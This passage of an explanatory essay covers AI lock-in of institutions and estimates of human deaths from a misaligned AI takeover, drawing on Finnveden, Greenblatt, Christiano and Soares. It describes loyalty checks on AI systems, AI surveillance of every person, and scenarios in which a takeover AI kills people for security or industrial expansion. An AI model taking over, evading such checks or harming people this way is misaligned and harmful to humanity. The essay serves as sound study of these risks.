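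This became a public argument on 5 October 2026, when Elon Musk posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a great success condition for a biological bootloader. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the responses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that Musk had claimed we were building a "successor species". The post does not mention what should happen to humans afterwards. Nine years earlier, Altman had used the bootloader metaphor for the outcome that a merge would avoid.

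That same week, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to debate the risk of extinction from AI. In an open letter, Alexander argued that scientists should have time to make superintelligence safe. He wrote that banning it forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One critic accused people like Alexander of preferring "human disempowerment (via AI utopia)" to ordinary human progress. Torres goes further and counts Alexander among those who want digital beings to replace our species. In the passage quoted from his letter, Alexander supports building superintelligence but does not call for the end of biological humans.

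Torres opposes both digital descendants and AI successors, expecting either to end in human extinction. Torres argues that if greatly enhanced digital minds ran the world, biological humans would have no use and would take up resources those minds could use for other purposes. Torres therefore thinks coexistence is implausible, even if the people planning for digital descendants sincerely want it. Torres also claims that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want such beings to take over, but cites no survey.

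A society will not necessarily get rid of people who are useless to it. Most societies support retired people who will never work again. Torres's point about resources is stronger once growth nears physical limits, because the land and energy that humans use would then become valuable to everyone else. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income now goes to natural resources, and they expect that share to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world. Setting aside a whole planet could be expensive even for a society rich enough to maintain a few nature reserves at little cost.

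Hanson's main reason for optimism is that ems would be enough like us to respect retired people's savings, partly because they would retire themselves. Copies of the 1,000 most productive people might not respect those savings, but they would at least start with human attitudes to old age and property. AI systems trained on human writing might learn those attitudes too but, as with the diary model, they could imitate what people write about their values without sharing the causes of those values.

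## Could AI fix institutions and values in place for millions of years?

Human savings could outlast generations of machine officials only if an institution enforced property rights the whole time. Few governments have lasted even a few centuries without major change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make possible far more durable governments, which could pursue almost any aims for millions of years.

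### What the claim is

"AGI and Lock-in" argues for three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists. First, people could record complicated values in detail and preserve the record without loss. Second, with enough investment, they could build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values themselves called for an end. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

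These are claims about what would be technically feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone will fix institutions in place this way, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might want an institution that even its founders could never change. They also don't claim that this would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives. They assume AI that can do any task, including physical work with robots, at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent.

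They define lock-in as an event before which the long-run future of some important feature of the world is really uncertain, and after which far fewer outcomes have a serious chance. By this definition human extinction is a lock-in event, even though it preserves nobody's values.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid. They are less certain that AI systems would keep their values, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible cause of change. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they give this a probability of at least 20%.

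### Why earlier regimes did not last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". The old religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden and colleagues trace such failures to foreign enemies, rebellion, the ageing and death of rulers, and new technologies that favour new values.

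AGI could weaken each of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems do not age, and loyal machines in the army and police would not join a coup. Inventions would stop upsetting the order once a civilisation had invented every major technology, a point called technological maturity.

The evidence is mixed on how much leaders' deaths contribute to political change. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and immortality alone would do little to keep them in place.

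Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives a similar list in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). He adds that governments have never been able to monitor everything in their territory, and that elected governments keep trying to improve people's lives. Advanced technology would give governments more control and might leave less to improve, so even a well-meaning government could decide to keep things as they are.

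### Recording values and copying them without error

The people who wrote the Bible still influence others, but nobody can ask them about technologies they never imagined, and they did not write down enough to show what they would have said. If brain emulation works, a government could store its founders' minds and consult them. Otherwise, it could have an AI system discuss hundreds of borderline cases with the founders while they are still alive, and store that system. Finnveden and colleagues expect such records to work for very different aims, such as making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons or honouring a particular religion.

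The record then has to survive. Computers store information as discrete digits, so they can restore a damaged copy exactly if they can determine the original digits. The simplest way to determine them is to keep several copies and use the digits that most copies share.

Suppose there are three copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given period, and that they fail independently. At the end of every period, computers compare the copies and overwrite any that disagrees with the other two. The record is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same period. With p as the chance that one copy fails, this has probability

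P(majority fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can fail, and the second covers all three failing. For p = 0.01, the result is about 0.03%. More copies lower it further, as the table shows.

| Copies | Chance of losing the record in one period | In 1,000 periods | In 1 million periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |
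| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 29% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

Regular repair matters as much as the number of copies. If nobody repaired the copies for 100 periods, each would have a 63% chance of being corrupt by the end. The chance that at least two of the three were corrupt would be 70%, so three copies would be worse than one. With repairs after every period, the chance of losing the record over the same time would be 3%.

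Engineers have more efficient methods than plain repetition. Similar voting can protect calculations as well as stored data, and Finnveden and colleagues note that the extra hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

All these figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per period of an event that corrupts every copy at once. Even with eleven copies, the record would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting 7,000 periods, and having a hundred copies would not improve those odds.

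Finnveden and colleagues would store copies of the record of what an institution's founders wanted around the world, and eventually in space, so that a meteor hitting one computer wouldn't destroy them all. Distance doesn't protect against a flaw in the software that every site runs, or against a mistake in the original record. If that record misstates what the founders wanted, every copy will contain the same error.

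### Keeping AI systems loyal

A government also has to act on its values in a changing world. An AI system that learns about that world may change its values in the process, even if its hardware never makes an error. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits and intuitions rather than a separate list that learning doesn't affect, and an AGI's values may be the same.

Finnveden and colleagues propose frequent resets as one remedy. When a new kind of dilemma arises, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI and gives them the evidence in different orders. If their verdicts differ, the order may be influencing them. Copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, and testers put systems through simulated crises and search their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. The institution can also keep its systems away from arguments that repeatedly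 cause trouble. A very cautious institution could halt work in philosophy, or even the development of technology.

These measures work best against random drift. If the same experience shifts every copy in the same direction, a vote among them won't reveal the shift, and supervisors built to the same design may miss the same things. Less informed copies might notice the change, but they could also mistake a good decision for a bad one because they lack the relevant facts. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that treating AI systems this way could be seriously wrong if the systems have interests, though this concern might not deter an unscrupulous government.

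In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". He also sees many good reasons to doubt that AGI would keep its values in a separate module, unaffected by everything else it learns. The resets don't require such a module, so this objection doesn't rule them out, but nobody has run an institution this way for even a decade. A society that stopped changing would remove some of the causes of software rot, but if it stopped too early it might never be able to leave Earth.

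The first systems would also need the right aims, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. They think lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. The AI need not be smarter than people, and its aims need only be close to those of its founders, who might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to an endless series of them. A dominant institution could also ban less carefully built AI, so its own systems would not have to compete, and it could run slow, expensive checks.

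Only an institution that already dominates has that last advantage. Developers racing to build the first AGI would have to solve the problem without it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if those developers failed, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. They do not examine whether it could then fix its own aims in place.

### Disasters and rebels

Natural disasters are a smaller threat to an AI-run institution than to humans. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a natural disaster causing extinction or a collapse without recovery this century. The main global danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems do not need food or catch diseases, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. This would not protect people living under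 the institution unless its aims included keeping them alive.

To explain how an institution could withstand rebels, Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AI would do all the essential work, so a strike could not bring it down. In principle, the institution could also assign one AI system to watch each person around the clock. In 2022, renting enough chips to match or exceed the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people would cost over $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output at the time. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so the cost could become manageable.

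They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. People could still vote to change the laws if the founders had allowed for that.

Alien civilisations are the main outsiders that a world government could not control in advance. Finnveden and colleagues expect no contact with them for billions of years, and Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion. Either estimate undermines claims that institutions and values could stay fixed for trillions of years, but not claims about the next few million.

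### How lock-in might come about

William MacAskill thinks events with extremely long-lasting effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. His *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably make the future better or worse. It describes seven ways this could happen.

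| Mechanism | How it could make early choices last |
|---|---|
| Institutions run by AGI | An AGI enforces a constitution or treaty, and its makers keep the original to check later versions |
| Immortality | The same people, or digital copies of them, stay in power |
| Designing new beings | Each generation receives the values its makers choose |
| Strong self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable, such as faith in a religion or loyalty to a party |
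| Extreme technological advancement | Few inventions, disasters or mistakes remain to upset a ruler's plans |
| Global concentration of power | No rival can force a change |
| Defence-dominance | Defenders have such an advantage that even weak states keep their territory |

The third mechanism could make surveillance unnecessary, because a dictator would have no reason to watch people designed never to rebel. It could also operate in a free society. If moral progress depends partly on children disagreeing with their parents, parents who choose their children's values might end that progress without meaning to.

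Defence-dominance could fix institutions and values in place without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first can keep it. Settlers might claim systems by arriving first, buy them at auction or receive them under an agreed scheme. Even if they traded afterwards, the first allocation would strongly influence the final one. MacAskill thinks this allocation could happen soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. But one minute of that output equals tens of millions of years of present human energy use, so collecting it would first require an enormous industry in space. No one knows whether defenders will have the advantage, either. MacAskill notes that castles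 and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them.

A government could make itself permanent in steps. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, then use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, doubling each time. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Six steps last 630 years, and seventeen last 1.3 million. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing six is 53% and the chance of completing seventeen is 17%. At 99% per step, the chances are 94% and 84%. The number of steps grows slowly as the total time increases, but leaders would have to be extremely reliable at each one.

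People would have reasons to try to fix institutions in place. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that people might need very stable institutions just to live out their natural lives in safety. Much of the work would then already be done, and making the institutions even more stable might take little extra effort. Rivals might also jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise.

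MacAskill expects about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, measured as variance, to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement and is not based on a model.

He also thinks human extinction might determine less about the long-term future than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Together, these figures imply at least a 75% chance that another civilisation would take our place. That affects how much value extinction would destroy, but not whether humans persist.

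### Competition

In his blog series on why this could be the most important century, Karnofsky suggested that transformative AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He reports an objection from Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that competition between societies would keep the world changing. Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition than other sources of change, since advanced societies could still attack one another.

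Karnofsky replies that competition might end if the first country to automate research took over, if the great powers divided up the galaxy and agreed to leave one another alone, or if settlements in space proved too hard to attack. He adds that even if competition continued, its result might be predictable, because it would favour ambitious, aggressive and hard-working digital beings that do little except acquire resources. He says he is "far from confident" in this reasoning.

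They disagree partly about how far ahead a leader could get. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months might amount to several centuries of technology. For three months to equal 300 years, progress would have to be 1,200 times its normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress at least a century of progress into ten years. At exactly that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years. Hanson says the only scenario that comes close to producing a permanent world ruler is a single AI suddenly outstripping all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

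Hanson also objects to MacAskill's proposed safeguards. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill recommends a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choices, with limits on competition in the meantime. A central power strong enough to enforce those limits could also fix values in place, and Hanson guesses that values would converge faster under such a power than under open competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that preventing a worse lock-in means locking in some institutions, but acknowledging it doesn't settle who would restrain the central power.

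Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what would happen if nobody gained control. In an "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, though nobody had decided that humanity should farm. Selection among AI systems could work similarly.

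Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability cannot be lower than

P(no world government) × P(no coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Assadi gives no numbers of his own. If each condition had an even chance of holding, the minimum would be 12.5%. To get it below 1%, someone would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition, or might break up after a million years and leave most of the future to its successors.

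Assadi weighs both sides of each condition. On world government, he notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure is too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%. A 75% share might still be enough for conquest, but nuclear weapons let much poorer states defend themselves.

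Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated without any outside authority by limiting their numbers and rotating fishing spots. Countries also agreed to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rivals might one day build machines together to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the software. In 2015 the organisers of a programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked reliable but could give false results. The winner's program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

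Settling space could help or hinder lock-in. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans had no farmers to compete with until ships could reach them, and the distance between stars might protect settlers in the same way. But distance would also make it harder to keep settlers loyal. A message takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way, so distant settlements could not rely on one another to correct mistakes promptly.

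Finnveden and colleagues think error correction could still keep each settlement true to the original, with rules agreed in advance for resolving differences when two settlements meet. But the more settlements there are, the more likely it is that at least one will change. If each of 10,000 settlements had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently losing its original values, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one losing them. A single stray settlement might not matter if defenders had the advantage over attackers, but otherwise it could become the kind of rival that a world government had once ruled out.

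### What anyone could predict beforehand

Karnofsky argues that lock-in is more likely over longer periods, because a society that avoids it will keep getting new chances to choose it, while a few years under leaders who want it could make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly reason that lock-in would eventually happen if its chance each year stayed the same. But that chance could fall if societies learned to guard against it.

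Lock-in would only have to last a few centuries to matter in 2500. An institution founded today would have a 90% chance of surviving until then if its chance of ending were about 0.02% a year. For the same chance of lasting a million years, that annual risk would have to be about 2,000 times lower. Repairs and loyalty checks that fall far short of what Finnveden and colleagues hope for could therefore still determine how people live in 2500.

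In Tetlock's data, forecasting errors grew with every extra year. But once an institution had locked in some feature of society, a forecast about that feature for 500 years ahead might be almost as reliable as one for five. This would not help someone forecasting before the lock-in, who might know that the outcome would last but not what it would be. If three constitutions were equally likely to win, and the winner would last, the best forecast would give each a one-third chance of being in force, whether in the year after the win or in 2500.

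Humans might not be part of a future in which institutions and values were fixed. A constitution that guaranteed human rights would require living humans, and one that banned new technology might keep their lives recognisable. But an AI told to do whatever its founders would have wanted could keep consulting its records of them after the last human had died. Even if people survived, a constitution that humans had written but no one could amend would leave them without influence. To avoid that, the founders would have to leave later generations able to change their minds.

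## If misaligned AI took over, would it keep humans alive?

If an AGI with aims its developers did not intend took over, humans would lose their influence but not necessarily their lives. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he breaks his estimate into parts that others can dispute separately.

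### What counts as takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with humans and largely honor those deals, or where brain emulations hold an appreciable share of power.

Extinction means that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If well-informed people freely choose to stop existing or to become something very unlike humans, that does not count. Death includes changing people without their consent so deeply that they become someone else, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. Uploading someone (making a brain emulation from them) counts as death only if they did not agree to it and would still object after reflection.

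Greenblatt would not call it extinction if everyone willingly became an upload, even though no members of *Homo sapiens* would remain. His estimate also covers only the 300 years after a takeover. If AI took over in 2035, the estimate would cover the years to 2335, and humans could still die out before 2500.

### Three causes of death

People could die in the takeover itself. An AI with only a small advantage might kill many people to improve its chances of winning, or to stop people from threatening it later. Other AIs might kill many more in failed attempts. A very powerful AI would have less need to kill, and some AIs might want to keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost no one.

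Industrial expansion could kill people after an AI takeover. The AI's factories might boil the oceans, or its machines might take the planet apart for materials, even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a slower version without a takeover, in which robots gain power gradually and legally, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

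An AI might also want people dead. Humans feature so heavily in training that an AI could develop strong preferences about them, some possibly hostile. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
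| AI that wants people dead | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

The takeover figures assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If the causes were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is

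0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

This is an average over very different outcomes, and he does not claim that a death toll of about half is the most likely one.

### What it would cost to spare humans

Greenblatt thinks an AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He puts the chance of extinction at only 25% because he estimates that sparing people would delay the expansion very little, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

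A delay has a price because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), a spacecraft that left today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.6 billion light years away. If it left a year later, that limit would be about one light year shorter. The volume within reach depends on the cube of this distance, R, so a delay of t years loses a share of roughly

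3t / R

That is about 1 part in 5.5 billion for one year and about 1 part in 66 billion for one month. Both fit Greenblatt's estimate that sparing humans would require AIs to give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, reached a similar figure in a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more to protect the environment or avoid killing strangers. An AI might therefore spare humans even if it cared about them only very slightly.

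On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that an AI would need a reason to preserve humans even if doing so took few of its resources. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones at home, but you almost certainly don't. Keeping 8 billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, which is trivial for an AI that can harvest a star's energy, but the AI could use that power for something else. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, keeping humans alive would also require it to leave a gap that followed Earth and prevent the collectors' heat from cooking the planet.

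Greenblatt agrees that the AI needs a reason to keep humans alive, though a very weak one might be enough. How weak depends on how the AI weighs lives against resources. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that counts killing a person as a loss of 1 unit and having a star to use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would value 8 billion lives as much as 8 million stars, far more than our solar system, so the reader expected it to keep people alive. But a large galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, so the AI would let everyone die if sparing them meant losing even one such galaxy. The argument that sparing humans takes only a small share of the AI's resources works best if the AI would give up a small share however many stars that share contained. Many people have values of this kind, and few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a spare galaxy.

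### When slight concern would not be enough

An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a short delay. Suppose it valued resources 1% less for each year it had to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 1/1,200, which is about 55 million times the share of the universe lost in that month. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from a victory that took time and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

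Competition could make delay just as harmful to an AI. If the AIs' industries doubled every month, as output does in Hanson's em economy, an AI that stopped for a month to move people into shelters would end up half the size of a rival that carried on. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster would hardly increase the total resources available, but it could give one side a much larger share of them. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would make such conflicts short. Humans would then face less danger from competition between AIs, but their survival would depend on the leading AI's goals.

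An AI might also care slightly about humans but neglect to act on it. People and organisations are usually bad at pursuing goals that require few resources, matter little to them and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

He first estimates about a 20% chance that slight concern would fail for any of these reasons. He then lowers this to 15% because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources.

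### Would AI care at all?

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. If c is that chance and f is the chance that the motive fails to save most people, then

P(expansion kills a large share of people) ≈ 1 − c × (1 − f)

With c at 85% and f at 15%, the result is 28%. Greenblatt settles on about 25%, partly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. The next table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

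| Inputs | Chance that expansion kills a large share of people |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's: c = 85%, f = 15% | 28% |
| Slight concern fails twice as often: f = 30% | About 40% |
| Even odds that the AI cares: c = 50% | 58% |
| The AI probably does not care: c = 12.5% | 89% |

The estimated chance of extinction therefore depends mostly on c. Doubling the chance of extinction from an AI that wants people dead, or from the takeover itself, would add only four or five percentage points to the total. The number of deaths, however, depends almost as much on the takeover itself as on industrial expansion.

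Greenblatt does little to support the 85%. He lists reasons an AI might want humans alive but says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. The last row of the table uses the midpoint of a range from the reader who gave the star example. That reader put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%.

Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Preferences form in messy ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all. The same messy process could also make an AI slightly dislike humans, and if sparing them takes so few resources, that could be enough for it to kill them.

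Soares argues that making an AI care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right aims. He compares humans with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. An AI might like having humans around too, but it might prefer something else it could build from the same atoms.

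He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counts that as killing us. Similarly, people who preserved nature might change it to stop wild animals from suffering. Part of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore about what counts as survival.

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a comparison with habitat loss, noting that people destroy forests where chimpanzees live because they want more land and wood, without wishing the animals harm. Conservationists try to stop this, but *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* describes the wish to preserve nature as a peculiar human drive that an AI would probably lack.

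Soares also argues that an AI that didn't care about humans might kill them deliberately, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The threat is therefore a weak reason for a securely dominant AI to kill everyone, but a stronger one for an AI that is still fighting for control.

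### Trade with other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive because someone else would give it something in return. In the simplest case, the AI meets aliens who want humans to survive and have something to trade.

Some proposed trades need no contact between the parties. In acausal trade, each party predicts how the other would behave and acts on that prediction. An AI might spare humans because it expects that, in return, a distant civilisation will use some of that civilisation's resources in ways the AI would like. Christiano suggests that a surviving civilisation could also simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to treat humans well.

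A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

Greenblatt argues that these kinds of trade could work even if only a tiny fraction of other civilisations cared about humans, provided those that did were willing to spend a reasonable amount. The AI would also have to take at least one of these kinds of trade seriously, which he says is not obvious. The reader with the star example doubted that many aliens would care in the right way, because they would have to regret the absence of humans so specifically that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for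 it.

Trade with aliens may also give an AI more reason to keep information about people than to keep them alive. Contact might be billions of years away, and an AI could store scans of people's brains until it found a buyer instead of looking after a human population. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save brain states to sell to aliens.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin expects more deaths from a takeover than Greenblatt does, and he thinks a middling death toll is unlikely. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies can also keep deaths low until their defences fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals.

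Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The comparison is loose, because an AI could choose whom to spare. Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would calmly base its decision on how many galaxies it would lose, since today's AI systems often seem irrational or malicious when they defy people.

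He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die on average. We can reproduce this figure by assuming that all takeovers fall in the last two groups, which add up to 37%, and that half of people die in the 8% group:

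(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, the futures with few deaths are the ones where AI never takes over. Greenblatt's average of about 50% could also come mostly from extreme outcomes, so they mainly disagree about how often a takeover kills nearly everyone.

Levin groups extinction with the survival of a tiny remnant, but the difference matters for whether the species survives. Killing the last few people is harder than killing most people. Researchers writing in Scientific American concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave some survivors, and that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though the researchers still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. After a takeover, any survivors would also need the AI to leave them alone.

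### Chances given a takeover and chances overall

Greenblatt's 25% applies only if misaligned AI takes over. The overall chance of extinction from takeover is that 25% multiplied by the chance that a takeover happens.

Most of the numbers in the news are estimates of the overall chance of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. If takeover were the only route to extinction and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover were right, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover, and a 20% chance would require 80%. People who give such estimates may instead consider a takeover deadlier than Greenblatt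 does, or think AI could cause extinction in other ways.

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he gave newer estimates in his *personal statement on joining the openai board*. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. If we treat loss of control as a takeover and apply Greenblatt's 25%, the chance of a takeover in the next three years that leads to extinction is about 4%. For someone who thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, it is close to 15%.

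Combining two people's guesses in this way shows how the numbers fit together but doesn't make them more reliable. Christiano describes his figures as subjective beliefs and says he has no model that produces precise estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the remark that people who give such odds are offering "their gut feeling". The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but notes that AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

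Greenblatt's estimate combines several parts, but they are still guesses about an event with no precedent. In the discussion below Soares's post, one participant first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. Greenblatt and Christiano both say that the exact figure hardly affects how much they worry about AI, because a takeover would be very bad even if most people lived.

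### Uploads, shelters and reserves

The ways of keeping humans that take the fewest resources would preserve the least of their present lives. Greenblatt thinks an AI would need more resources to protect Earth than to keep people physically alive somewhere, and the fewest to keep them only as uploads.

| What the AI keeps | Rough cost as a share of its eventual resources | Biological species | Recognisable ways of life |
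|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, as a human reserve | Probably under a billionth | Continues | Could continue |
| People in shelters | Less than keeping Earth | Continues | Mostly end |
| Running uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth | Ends | Could continue only in simulation |
| Stored records of brains | No estimate | Ends | End |

Humans would have no real influence in any of these cases, because the AI would hold effectively all power. On a protected Earth, they might still work, marry and raise children much as they do now. In shelters on a planet without oceans or a biosphere, they would depend on machines for air and food, and the AI could decide where they lived and how many children they had. People disagree about whether uploads would count as human persistence, just as they do about Hanson's ems.

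In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they "mostly" expect superintelligence to kill us. They say it might keep records, such as preserved brains or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged, but they wouldn't consider that a good outcome. In 2023, Soares acknowledged that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He expected most such futures to begin with something he would call death.

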